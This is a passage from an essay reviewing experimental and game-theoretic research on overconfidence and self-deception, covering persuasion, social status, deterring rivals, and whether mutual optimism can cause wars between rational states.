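These correlations do not show that self-belief influenced the classmates. A student who happened to speak fluently in the tutorial could have impressed both her classmates and herself. Shared expectations could also explain the result for grades. If a tutor made the assignment sound easy, everyone in that group would predict high grades for themselves and each other, though this would not affect the ranks. It is also doubtful that these students were deceiving themselves. In the first week, their predictions of their own grades were unrelated to the grades they got, so they may have had little idea how they would do.

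In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) paid people to persuade someone of a particular conclusion. The persuaders processed information in a way that favoured this conclusion, came to believe it, and were then more persuasive. But someone who takes in mostly favourable information also has more favourable material to present, and that material could have persuaded the audience even if the persuader had not believed the conclusion.

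To isolate the effect of belief, researchers have to change it at random, which Schwardmann and van der Weele did in the second part of their experiment. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from one of two urns. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for contestants in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for the rest. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but about a quarter of contestants could expect to see the misleading colour. Each contestant then told four interviewers, one at a time, how likely they were to be in the top two. Contestants said only this one sentence, and the interviewers, who could earn money by judging accurately, watched them for a few more seconds.

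Among contestants who had performed equally well, those who saw a black ball received ratings 5.7 points higher. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimated that each extra point of private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by 0.32 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57).

This is the best evidence that private confidence persuades, because chance determined who became more confident. But it does not show that self-deception persuades, since the contestants became more confident because of information that happened to be misleading. If confidence from wishful motives works equally well, the four points of confidence that contestants gained from the prospect of an interview would have raised their ratings by only about 1.3 points.

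Other attempts to link belief to success have had weaker results. Soldà and colleagues reported the effect on persuasiveness in a working paper, then added the qualification "suggestive evidence" in the published article. The debaters whose initial beliefs happened to match the side they drew got slightly higher scores from the judges. A link of this strength would arise by chance nearly one time in ten, and these debaters may have known more arguments for a side they already believed in.

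### Sincere belief or confident speech

Confident people also make bolder claims, and the claims alone might persuade. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore estimated the effects of private and stated confidence separately and found them about equal. Each point of private confidence added 0.29 to a contestant's rating when stated confidence was held constant, and each point of stated confidence added 0.28 when private confidence was held constant.

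Suppose three contestants performed equally well. The first believes her chance is 50 per cent and says so. The second believes the same but claims 80 per cent. The third believes her chance is 80 per cent and says so. By these estimates, the bluffer would get a rating about 8.5 points higher than the honest doubter, and the sincere optimist would get nearly 9 points more than the bluffer. Bluffing would therefore give a contestant about half of the optimist's advantage over the doubter, without any false belief.

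Both parts of this result are uncertain. Contestants chose what to claim, so those who claimed more may have differed in other ways. The interval for private confidence is also wide, from 0.03 to 0.55, so the sincere optimist's advantage over the bluffer could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

If sincerity works by removing signs of lying, it should matter most to listeners who can spot those signs. In a third of the sessions, interviewers first took a three-minute tutorial on detecting lies. Private confidence did not raise the ratings in these sessions, and the interviewers were good at identifying who was in the top two. This would count against the theory, but a failure in the randomisation meant that very few of these contestants saw a ball of the wrong colour, so Schwardmann and van der Weele could not properly separate their confidence from their ability.

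Readers can't see a writer's face or hear their voice, so sincerity should help less in writing than in person. The weak result in Soldà and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, but their experiment also differed from the Munich one in many other ways.

People may also overrate the value of sincerity. In an experiment reported in *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded one true and one false account of a news event and tried to make both convincing. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67 per cent of the time and the false ones 51 per cent, and these expectations were inaccurate. The 16-point gap they expected is twice the gap Bond and DePaulo found between how often people believe true statements and lies in general.

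### How long the belief lasts

A flattering belief is less useful in repeated contests if the first few defeats destroy it. Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, gave 71 people four general-knowledge tests of ten questions each. About half had an answer key for the first test and averaged 7.9, compared with 4.5 for the others. Nobody had a key for the later tests, and before each one people looked over the questions and predicted their score. The table shows how much they overestimated it.

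| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had the answers to Test 1** | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| **Never had the answers** | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Chance and colleagues concluded that self-deception had disappeared by the last test, because the remaining error of 0.42 was not statistically significant. With only 36 people in the group, a small bias could have remained undetected. The bias came mainly from people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring self-flattery, which suggests a motive. But people may also have looked at an answer and honestly thought they would have known it.

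In a second experiment, with 148 people, the same group had an answer key again for the third test. Their predictions became inflated again, even though they had already learned their real level from an honest score on the second test.

The kind of feedback also seems to matter. In one experiment in *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, the bias survived ambiguous bad news but not real bad news. This fits Compte and Postlewaite's argument that a bias is easier to maintain when results are ambiguous. Yet some people stay overconfident even after clear feedback, like the managers in Huffman, Raymond and Shvets's study who misremembered their past ranks.

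A persuader also needs the audience to stay mistaken. In Lamba and Nityananda's study, students still rated self-confident classmates more highly after six weeks, but their average error in predicting each other's grades had fallen from 1.9 grades to 1.3.

### From persuasion to material payoff

A trait that helps people persuade interviewers does not necessarily have an evolutionary advantage. In Munich, the interviewers' ratings of the four contestants in a group had to add up to 200 per cent. If all four became equally overconfident, none would gain, but if only one became more confident, that person would gain at the others' expense. The bias could therefore still spread, as it does in Johnson and Fowler's prisoner's dilemma.

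The contestants also never had to act on their inflated self-image, apart from losing a few cents for a poor estimate. In a resource contest, the same belief would lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent overestimates its chance of winning every fight by δ, and its true chances range evenly from 0 to 1. With a prize of V and a cost of defeat of C, the extra fights it enters cost it an average of

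(V + C)δ²/2

per opportunity. If V and C are both 10 and δ is 0.06, which is the average effect in the two Munich experiments, the loss is 0.036.

Now suppose that the agent also faces an audience once per opportunity to fight, and that raising the audience's estimate of its ability from 0 to 100 per cent would be worth 10. If the Munich estimate of 0.32 applies, the bias gains the agent 10 × 0.32 × 0.06, or about 0.19, which is five times the loss. As in Heifetz and colleagues' contest, a larger bias raises the loss faster than the gain, so the net benefit is greatest at a bias of 16 points and falls to zero at 32.

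This calculation assumes that the audience does not learn to discount confidence, and it extrapolates from interviews that lasted a few seconds. It shows only that an effect as small as the one in Munich could favour a modest bias. For genetic selection to favour that bias, the gains would also have to lead to more surviving offspring, which none of these experiments measured.

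## Does overconfidence win status and deter competitors?

The Munich interviewers judged strangers whom they had no reason to follow or fear. In other settings, people who seem confident may also gain status in their group, meaning respect and influence over joint decisions, and may deter rivals from competing with them. Colleagues want to work with someone able and lose by trusting the wrong person, whereas rivals want the same prize and lose by leaving it to someone they could easily have beaten.

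### Status in groups

Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) proposed that people overrate themselves because doing so raises their status. In one study, 242 business students marked which names, events and books they recognised on a list that included some invented entries, such as "Queen Shaddock". Students who claimed to recognise many of the invented entries were overrating their knowledge, and at the end of term these students had the highest status in their project groups. Overconfident people tended to speak first, dominate the conversation and defer little to others, and their groups saw them as competent.

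Studies of this kind have trouble separating confidence from ability. In *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a book by Moore, Krueger and Heck endorse Moore's warning that confident people may succeed because of their ability rather than their confidence. Comparing self-ratings with test scores only partly solves this problem. Someone who was unlucky on the test may look overconfident, yet colleagues may respect them for real ability that the test missed.

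Krueger and Heck also describe an experiment by Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) in which people led to expect a high score on a test did no better than those led to expect a low one. So if confidence helps in such settings, it probably does so through its effect on other people.

### When the truth comes out

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) studied whether overconfident people lose status when a group learns their actual ability. In three studies, overconfident people had higher status at first, and clear evidence of their actual performance did not lower their status below that of people with accurate self-images. In earlier eyewitness experiments, by contrast, witnesses who were confident about one memory and turned out to be wrong were less believable about others.

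Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, attribute the conflicting findings to differences in how people express confidence. The witnesses stated theirs in words, whereas members of a group mostly show it through posture and tone of voice.

In the first experiment, 444 online workers chose between two possible partners for a task that involved recognising emotions in photographs. Their chance of winning 50 dollars depended on both their own score and their partner's. Half of them read statements in which one candidate said he had done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other said he had probably scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. One spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other hunched forward, looked down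 and spoke softly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average in the practice round, and chose again.

The table shows how many participants preferred the confident candidate, in this experiment and in a repetition with 201 people and a different task.

| | Before learning the scores | After learning the scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Words, first experiment** | 68% | 40% |
| **Words, repetition** | 59% | 36% |
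| **Manner, first experiment** | 69% | 67% |
| **Manner, repetition** | 69% | 66% |

In a further experiment with 311 participants and female candidates, the effect of the scores again depended on how the candidates had expressed their confidence.

The ratings behind these choices suggest that punishment for boasting is only part of the explanation. In the first experiment, the confident candidate's rating on a six-point scale fell to 2.8 whether he had expressed his confidence in words or through his manner. The rating of the cautious candidate who had only looked timid also fell, from 3.07 to 2.45, but the one who had said he probably scored below average stayed at 3.19. Participants seem to have given him credit for being right about himself. About two thirds of the difference between words and manner came from the cautious candidates, and the proportion was similar when the experiment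 was repeated.

Tenney and colleagues argue that a confident manner keeps its appeal after bad news because it is deniable. A loud voice does not commit the speaker to any particular chance of success, or even to a view about the task. In a later experiment, a confident manner also did harm when it was clearly tied to a claim that participants could check. This counts against the alternative explanation that a confident manner is so attractive that nothing can undo its effect.

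Even spoken overconfidence can benefit the speaker if the truth rarely comes out. In the first experiment, the boastful candidate led the modest one by 1.20 points before participants learned the scores and trailed by 0.39 afterwards. If a point is worth the same in both situations, a poor performer gains on average by boasting as long as listeners learn the truth less than about 75 per cent of the time. In the repetition, this threshold was about 60 per cent.

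### Scaring off rivals

*Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior* (Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on deterrence. Participants took an intelligence test and stated how likely they were to be in the top half of their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. The average answer was 63.4 per cent. The researchers then put them in pairs, each with a sender and a receiver. In some versions, the receiver saw the sender's stated confidence and chose either a safe alternative or a contest that the person with the higher test score would win.

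When senders gained if the receiver stayed out of the contest, men stated higher confidence than they otherwise did, but women did not. When senders gained from luring the receiver in, both men and women stated lower confidence. Senders did not change their statements when an anonymous partner would see them but had no choice to make.

Receivers were very likely to compete when their own stated confidence was higher than the sender's, and rarely competed when it was lower. The published version, *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018), reports the same pattern.

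A general tendency to think well of oneself does not easily explain the downward shift. The shift also shows that deterrence favours overconfidence only when keeping a rival away is worth more than a chance to beat them. A competitor who would win most contests may do better by seeming weak.

Murphy, von Hippel and colleagues (2015) used dating profiles to study how overconfidence affects both potential partners and rivals. Overconfident people came across as more confident, which made them more desirable, but also as more arrogant, which cancelled this advantage. Potential rivals, however, were less willing to compete with someone who seemed confident and arrogant. Overconfident people were also more willing to compete for a partner. In a simulation based on these effects, overconfidence helped people find mates if they faced competition. An arrogant manner may therefore help in a contest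 even when it doesn't make someone more liked or respected. Because the simulation relied on judgements of profiles, it does not show that overconfident people have more partners in real life.

### Why cheap confidence should stop working

If anyone can scare off rivals by seeming confident, everyone has a reason to seem confident, and rivals then have no reason to take notice. Charness and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that making a false claim about one's ability reduces one's payoff by c.

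Suppose half of all people are strong and half are weak, and nobody can tell which type anyone else is. One person, the sender, claims to be strong or weak, and a rival decides whether to compete. A strong person who competes against a weak one gains 10 and the weak one loses 10, while equals gain nothing. If the rival stays out, both receive 4. These numbers are invented but satisfy the model's assumptions. Weak rivals always stay out. A strong rival should compete if the sender is more than 40 per cent likely to be weak.

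If there is no penalty for lying, all weak senders claim to be strong. The chance that someone who makes this claim is weak is then still 50 per cent, so strong rivals compete anyway and the claim deters nobody. If the penalty is more than 7, lying is never worthwhile. Keeping out a strong rival raises a weak sender's payoff by 14, but only half of rivals are strong, so a lie gains at most 7 on average. All claims are then true, and strong rivals stay away from anyone who claims to be strong.

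Between these extremes, two thirds of weak senders lie, so 40 per cent of claims to strength are false and strong rivals are indifferent between competing and staying out. A claim deters a share c/7 of strong rivals, where c is the penalty for lying. This share is 10 per cent when the penalty is 0.7 and 90 per cent when it is 6.3. The amount of lying is the same in both cases, so widespread boasting is poor evidence that boasting deters strong rivals.

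Rivals may also judge by who seems more confident, as Charness and colleagues' receivers did. Each side then has a reason to appear slightly more confident than the other. In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2023) describe such an "arms race" among politicians and argue that it can put incompetent leaders into office.

In practice, the penalty for a false claim might come from being challenged, being found out, or having to deal with the same people again.

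A challenge penalizes boasting only if it hurts a boaster more than a modest person of equal ability. In Charness and colleagues' model it does not, because the result depends only on the two contestants' abilities, and a weak person who admits to being weak faces the same strong rivals. A challenge could hurt boasters more if boasting made backing down harder. In a fight over territory, for example, a modest animal could retreat unhurt at the first sign of trouble, whereas one that had threatened its rival might be too close to escape.

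Tenney and colleagues' experiments show that observers penalize overconfident spoken claims once they are exposed, but exposure does much less to discourage people from faking a confident manner. The manner was also not hard to fake, since actors played the confident candidates, and in some of the experiments the researchers did. This is a problem for Dawson and de Meza's signalling theory, which requires real self-belief to be hard to imitate, although confidence is easier to fake in a 30-second video than over a long acquaintance. The model implies that people should have stopped trusting a confident manner long ago. They may still trust it because most people who look confident in everyday life are not acting, so the manner remains somewhat informative. The deniability that protects the speaker may also make it harder for observers to learn that the manner misled them.

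Repeated meetings probably weaken confidence as a signal of ability, because they give people more chances to find out how able someone is, but these studies suggest that this happens slowly. The overconfident business students still had high status at the end of term, and Lamba and Nityananda's students still rated self-confident classmates more highly after six weeks. Tenney and colleagues' participants learned of only one poor score, which is easier to excuse than a long series of failures.

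### The truck drivers

A larger study, *Overconfidence and Social Signalling* (Burks, Carpenter, Goette and Rustichini, 2013), tested whether people overrate themselves to impress others. About a thousand trainee truck drivers took two cognitive tests and said which fifth of the group they thought they would be in. Many placed themselves too high, but as Benoît and Dubra showed, this alone does not prove a bias.

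Burks and co-authors therefore used a stricter test, which the drivers' answers failed. If drivers reason correctly from shared background knowledge and honestly name the fifth they most probably belong to, then more of those who name the top fifth should belong to it than to any other fifth. The same applies to drivers who name each of the other fifths. Suppose that 300 drivers name the top fifth. They could all have reasoned correctly and answered honestly if 100 belonged to the top fifth, 90 to the second and 110 to the other three combined, provided that none of those three had more than 100. If 80 belonged to the top fifth and 100 to the second, then either the difference arose by chance or some drivers misjudged themselves or answered dishonestly.

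The researchers also tested the idea that people overrate themselves because it feels good. If so, drivers with a high opinion of themselves should avoid learning their real rank, since they have the most to lose, but they were more likely to want the information. This is strong evidence against the idea that people protect a fragile self-image by avoiding the facts, but weaker evidence against pleasure as a motive, because confident people may look forward to good news.

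Finally, drivers whose personality tests showed that they cared more about the impression they made on others tended to rank themselves higher, as we would expect if overconfidence signals ability. But this is a correlation, and personality could affect self-ratings in other ways. Charness and colleagues also point out that the drivers had nothing to gain strategically from a high ranking, which makes it difficult to test the signalling explanation directly.

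### Belief or boast?

A person can gain status or deter competitors by appearing confident without believing anything false. The candidates in Tenney and colleagues' videos were acting, and the receivers in Charness and colleagues' study saw only a stated level of confidence, which a deliberate liar could also have given. Trivers's theory that self-deception serves to deceive others applies only where listeners can detect faked confidence.

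Some results nevertheless suggest that people do more than pretend. In the version of the experiment where senders gained by deterring their rivals, male receivers also stated higher confidence, although this could not help them. Charness and colleagues attribute this to habit. Looking strong is often useful, so people do it without thinking in similar situations. Hustling is rarer and takes more thought, and receivers did not lower their stated confidence when senders had a reason to understate theirs.

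The receivers' choices offer some further evidence on whether the men believed their high claims or made them out of habit. Women entered the deterrence contest less often than men, even though they had scored about as well on the test. Among men and women who had stated the same confidence, there was no significant difference in entry. If the men had merely exaggerated, a man who stated 70 per cent would privately have been less sure than a woman who stated 70 per cent, and should have competed less often. The lack of a significant difference therefore suggests that the men acted on their inflated figures. This is not conclusive, because men may also like competing more, which would offset the effect of any exaggeration.

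The truck drivers' answers leave the same doubt, because biased judgement and deliberate exaggeration would both fail the test that Burks and co-authors used. A private bet for enough money would help separate the two.

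## Can mutual optimism cause wars between rational opponents?

Confidence may scare off a rival, but if both sides are confident, neither may back down. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Each expects to gain more by fighting than the other will concede. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. It does not require both sides to expect to win. If one country puts its chance of victory at 45 per cent and the other puts its own at 70, the estimates add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot both be right.

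In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out a puzzle that any explanation of war between rational opponents has to solve. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both would do better under any division that gives each more than 0.4. As long as war damages both sides, some settlement is better for both, and it is unclear why rational leaders would fail to find one.

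Mutual optimism can rule out a peaceful deal. If each of these countries puts its chance of victory at 65 per cent, each expects 0.55 from a war, and no division can give both that much. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to 120 per cent or less. For mutual optimism to explain a war between rational opponents, each leader would also have to stay optimistic after noticing that the opponent is just as willing to fight.

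### A bet that nobody should accept

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism cannot cause wars between rational leaders. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide whether to bet that it is the higher one. If both agree to bet, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, or neither gains or loses if they tie, and each also pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either refuses, there is no bet and no fee.

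Suppose Alice rolls a 4. If Bob could have any number, she would beat three of the six and lose to two, so the bet looks worth 1/6 minus the fee. With a 3 she would expect to lose. A player who thinks only about their own die therefore bets after rolling a 4, 5 or 6.

But the bet takes place only if Bob agrees, and Bob also refuses with a 3 or less. Alice can then tie at best with a 4, so she should refuse, and so should Bob if he has a 4. Once nobody bets on a 4, a 5 can meet only a 5 or a 6 and can tie at best, so both players refuse with a 5. That leaves only 6s, which always tie, and both players would lose the fee, so nobody bets, whatever they roll.

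Countries receive secret reports about their troops and allies instead of dice. A country with a good report should ask why its opponent also wants to fight, and the likely answer is that the opponent has a good report too. Fey and Ramsay proved that war cannot occur in any crisis that meets the following conditions:

- The two sides have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information differs.
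- War is costly and happens only if both sides choose it.
- Either side can choose a settlement instead, and its terms do not depend on how the two sides behaved in the crisis.
- When war is about to begin, both sides know it.

The proof takes a few lines. Consider all the situations in which both sides would fight. Averaged over these, let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of winning, r₁ and r₂ their shares in a settlement, and c₁ and c₂ their costs of war. Each side prefers to fight, so p₁ − c₁ is at least r₁ and p₂ − c₂ is at least r₂. Adding these gives

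p₁ + p₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂ + c₁ + c₂.

Exactly one side wins a war, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, as do their shares. The inequality would therefore require war to cost nothing. The argument depends on the common prior, because without it the two sides would average using different probabilities, and their chances of winning could add up to more than 1.

Economists had already used this reasoning in "no-trade" theorems. If two people with a common prior would trade a risky asset only because their information differs, they cannot both know that each expects to gain from the trade, because the seller's willingness to sell gives the buyer a reason not to buy.

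### Which errors of reasoning matter

The theorem does not require perfect reasoning. Fey and Ramsay show that it also holds for leaders who ignore some bad news or fail to draw conclusions from silence. It stops holding if a leader rules out something true, such as certain defeat, or makes some subtler mistakes.

One of their examples can be retold as a story about a secret weapon. With probability 3/7 the weapon works and the country that owns it will win. The fuse is faulty with probability 2/7, and the guidance is faulty with probability 2/7. In either case the country will lose. If the weapon works, the country's leader is told that it does. If the fuse is faulty, the leader is told only that the guidance is fine. The leader should realise that they would have been told if the weapon worked, but instead puts the chance of victory at 3/5. If the guidance is faulty, the leader is told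 only that the fuse is fine and makes the same mistake.

This leader never puts the chance of victory below 60 per cent, although on average it is 43 per cent. The rival has no information about the weapon and correctly puts its own chance at 57 per cent. If the alternative is an equal split and war costs each side 0.05, both prefer to fight. The leader overestimates because the same hopeful possibility is used to offset two separate pieces of bad news. If the leader had heard nothing when the guidance was faulty, the leader would have correctly estimated 43 per cent in that case and settled. The rival could then have inferred that a leader who wanted to fight probably had a working weapon.

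### War as a gamble in bargaining

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that optimism causes war through the offers countries make. In their model, one country makes a single offer and its opponent either accepts it or goes to war. Only the opponent knows how strong it is.

For example, suppose a strong opponent would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong opponent will then accept a share of 0.6 or more, and a weak one will accept 0.3 or more. The table shows what the country making the offer gets, where q is the probability that its opponent is strong.

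| Share offered | Opponent is weak | Opponent is strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **0.3** | 0.7 | 0.2, after a war | 0.7 − 0.5q |

When q is 0.6 or less, the low offer is at least as good as the high one, so the country makes the low offer, and war follows if the opponent is strong. Slantchev and Tarar call the first country optimistic when q is in this range, and the opponent optimistic when it is strong. By these definitions, war breaks out if and only if both are optimistic.

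In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) object that this is true by definition, because the threshold for optimism is the point at which the country starts making risky offers. They also doubt that an opponent who knows its true chance of winning can be called optimistic. In the model, greater optimism makes war less likely once the country is making low offers, with the probability of war falling from one half to one tenth as q falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

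This last objection depends on the country being right about q. A country that is confident because most of its opponents really are weak will seldom meet a strong one, but in this model an overconfident country can end up at war often. Suppose 80 per cent of opponents are strong and the country believes only half are. It makes the low offer and ends up at war 80 per cent of the time, whereas a country with accurate beliefs would have made the high offer and avoided war. The mistaken country also gets 0.3 on average instead of 0.4.

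### Can one side impose peace?

War in the bargaining model seems to depend on the rule that a rejected offer means war. Once a strong opponent has rejected 0.3, the first country knows that its opponent is strong and would rather offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 than fight for an expected 0.2. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two countries had a "hot line", the first would call with a better offer. On this view, the first country is no longer optimistic when the war starts and fights only because the model's rules require it.

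Slantchev and Tarar answer that a country can remain optimistic after its offer is rejected if there are more than two kinds of opponent. Suppose that the opponent is equally likely to have a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning, and that war again costs each side 0.1. The first country does best by offering 0.15, which only the weakest opponent accepts. If the opponent refuses, the first country still thinks it has an even chance of facing the middle kind. Given another chance, it would risk war again by offering 0.4, which would leave it with 0.375 on average. Offering 0.65 would guarantee peace but leave it with only 0.35.

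They also argue that Fey and Ramsay's theorem rules out war for a reason unrelated to information. For example, both sides may know that each has an even chance of winning, that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.25, and that the only available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. War is worth 0.25 to each, so the second side would rather fight than accept 0.2. The theorem's conditions prevent it from fighting because they let the first side choose the settlement for both, even though a country cannot decline an invasion the way it can decline a trade.

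A hot line that could always prevent war would also remove any reason to make concessions. Slantchev and Tarar analysed a version of their model in which the satisfied country can keep reopening negotiations whenever its opponent chooses war. In that version, the satisfied country never concedes anything, and its opponent is stuck indefinitely with terms it considers worse than fighting.

Willingness to fight is also harder to interpret in a crisis than in a bet. Bob gains nothing by agreeing to bet on a low number, so his agreement is good evidence that his number is high. But a weak country may threaten war to get a better deal, and the steps a strong country takes to show it is not bluffing can lead to war.

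In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay describe their original conditions as a thought experiment to see whether mutual optimism would lead to war when nothing else could. This is a fair way to test the simple claim that two rational sides can both choose war because both expect to gain. It does not show that private information about strength is harmless in real crises, and they do not claim that it is.

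### Wars that either side can start

Fey and Ramsay later dropped the condition that both sides must choose war. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) gives examples in which either of two countries can start a war by attacking, and peace gives each a payoff of 0.5. A country's choice affects the outcome only if the other country stays peaceful, so it should decide as though it knew that the other would. This assumption can change its estimate of its own strength.

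In one example, each country is equally likely to be one of three types. The first can use a new weapon such as poison gas, the second can only defend against it, and the third can do neither. A country with the weapon beats a defenceless one 90 per cent of the time but beats a defended one only 30 per cent of the time. All other pairings are even. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, a defended country expects about 0.52 from fighting an unknown opponent, more than it gets from peace. But it has an advantage only over opponents with the weapon, who will attack anyway. Against opponents who won't attack, its chances are only even, so it stays at peace. Two defended countries can therefore both be optimistic and still not fight.

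In the other example, two of the three types are sound and the third has a weakness. A sound country beats a weak one 65 per cent of the time, and all other pairings are even. If each side loses 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins, a sound country expects only 0.45 from fighting an unknown opponent, so no type of country is optimistic. But if all sound countries attack, a country that stays peaceful must be weak, and attacking it is worth 0.55. Each sound country then has a reason to attack, and war breaks out in eight of nine cases. Peace is also a stable outcome, so the countries' expectations of each other determine whether they fight.

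Fey and Ramsay proved that when either side can start a war and the two have a common prior, war, if it occurs at all, must occur in some cases where at least one side is not optimistic. They compare this to an office shared by two students, either of whom can switch on the light. The light may be on when both are in, but it is also on when only one is, so we can't explain it by saying that both must be there.

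Other rational explanations for war do not require the two sides to disagree about who would win. A country may fight now because it expects to be weaker later and cannot trust its rival to keep a bargain. Lake attributes the American Revolution to this kind of commitment problem in *Why Was the American Revolution a War?*, since Britain could not credibly promise to restrain its authority over the colonies. Showing that leaders were confident before a war therefore does not show that confidence caused it.

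### What overconfidence adds

The no-war theorem assumes that rivals share a common prior, so it does not rule out wars caused by the kind of bias that evolutionary models try to explain. An agent that adds a fixed amount to its estimate of its own strength, whatever it learns, violates this assumption.

Suppose that in the dice game Alice and Bob each believe their own number counts as one higher than it is, and each knows the other believes this but considers it a mistake. If they ignore each other's decisions, both will bet on a 3 or more. Players with a 3 or 4 then drop out through the same unravelling as before. But a player with a 5 who expects to meet a 5 or a 6 thinks they will beat the 5 and tie with the 6, so they keep betting, as does anyone with a 6. The two now bet in one ninth of all games, and in those games each loses the fee on average.

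Alice still infers from Bob's willingness to bet that he has a high number. She allows for this, but overestimates what her own number is worth. Slantchev and Tarar describe the same situation between two states. If a leader is convinced that his country is superior and thinks his opponent cannot see it, the opponent's willingness to fight will not change his mind.

A small bias may not be enough to cause a war. In the earlier example of two equally strong countries, a settlement could satisfy both as long as their estimates of winning added up to no more than 120 per cent. If each overrates its chance by five percentage points, the estimates add up to 110 per cent, which narrows the range of acceptable deals from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55 but does not eliminate it. The bias would have to exceed ten points on each side to rule out every deal. The more destructive the war, the larger this bias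 has to be, so overconfidence should be most dangerous when leaders expect a short war that does little damage.

Johnson and Fowler's agents, like the states in the 2011 simulation by Johnson and colleagues, cannot bargain and learn nothing from a rival's decision to fight. These models can explain why overconfidence might spread among agents who fight, but they cannot show that it would lead to war between states that negotiate.

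### Evidence from naval battles

Leaders' beliefs before a war are hard to establish. After a century of research, historians still disagree about whether Germany's leaders expected a quick victory in 1914. Some researchers have instead looked for events that should make one side too optimistic. Crises are more likely to end in war when states mobilise secretly, and secret alliances are also associated with war. But states may do either because they already intend to fight.

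Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, found a way to test the theory without measuring beliefs. In the age of sail, an admiral who did not want to fight could usually try to sail away, though he might not escape. Lindsey reasoned that if a fleet that looks weaker chooses to fight, its admiral probably knows of some hidden advantage. So when both sides choose to fight, the number of ships and guns should predict the winner poorly.

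Suppose one fleet appears to have a strength of 20 and the other 10, but each admiral knows only his own fleet's true strength. True strengths follow exponential distributions with those averages, so low values are common and very high ones rare. If neither fighting nor retreating does any harm in itself, each admiral fights when his fleet's strength exceeds the enemy's expected strength. The stronger-looking fleet therefore fights when its true strength is above 10, and the weaker-looking fleet fights only when its true strength is above 20. Both fleets average 30 when they choose to fight, so neither has an advantage in the battles that both choose. If the weaker-looking fleet were trapped, it would have to fight whatever its true strength, which averages 10, and the other fleet would be the clear favourite.

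Unlike Alice and Bob, these admirals do not reason themselves out of fighting, because sailing away does not guarantee peace. Suppose a fleet wins a chase 40 per cent of the time, whether pursuing or fleeing. If the enemy wants to fight, sailing away lowers the chance of battle from 100 to 60 per cent. If the enemy is also leaving, it lowers the chance from 40 per cent to zero. The reduction is 40 percentage points either way, so the admiral's best choice does not depend on what the enemy has decided.

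Lindsey tested this on all British naval battles between squadrons from 1650 to 1833. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), visible strength predicted the outcome substantially less well when both sides could have sailed away than when only one could. This is good evidence that admirals took the enemy's visible strength into account and fought a visibly stronger enemy mainly when they knew something that improved their own chances.

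The admirals could have been overconfident and still produced this result. If both had overrated their own fleets by 5, they would have fought at true strengths above 5 and 15 instead of 10 and 20. In the battles that both chose, the two fleets' average strengths would then have been 25 each, so there would have been more battles, but the winner would have been just as hard to predict. Admirals with an escape route may also have fought mainly when the fleets looked evenly matched, which would make visible strength less informative even if nobody had hidden advantages.

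### Evidence from war games and officials

Experiments can measure beliefs directly. In *Overconfidence in Wargames*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006) had about 200 people play the leaders of rival countries and predict how well they would do. The players were overconfident on average, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Both tendencies were stronger among men. Players with more testosterone also had higher expectations, but this correlation did not hold among men or women separately, so testosterone may not have affected expectations.

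This is the most direct evidence that overconfidence and aggression go together, but the researchers did not assign confidence at random. People who enjoy competition may both expect to win and like attacking. The players also risked far less than a national leader does, and had no advisers or intelligence reports.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, ran a much larger study of people whose work involves such judgements. The participants were 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than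 a quarter of the time. Over two thirds of the participants would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

This is mainly overprecision, which makes people too sure of defeat as well as of victory. Another part of the study is more relevant to mutual optimism. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs of questions should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. The officials seem to have found it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false.

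Friedman suggests that this habit may contribute to mutual optimism. If officials in two rival countries each asked "How likely are we to win?" and had the same bias, their estimates would add up to about 110 per cent even if neither side had a flattering view of itself. By the earlier calculation, the extra 10 points alone would rule out a settlement only if the two sides' combined costs of war were less than a tenth of the value of what they were fighting over. But none of the questions Friedman describes were about the chances of the officials' own side in a war, where national pride or private information could make the bias larger or smaller.

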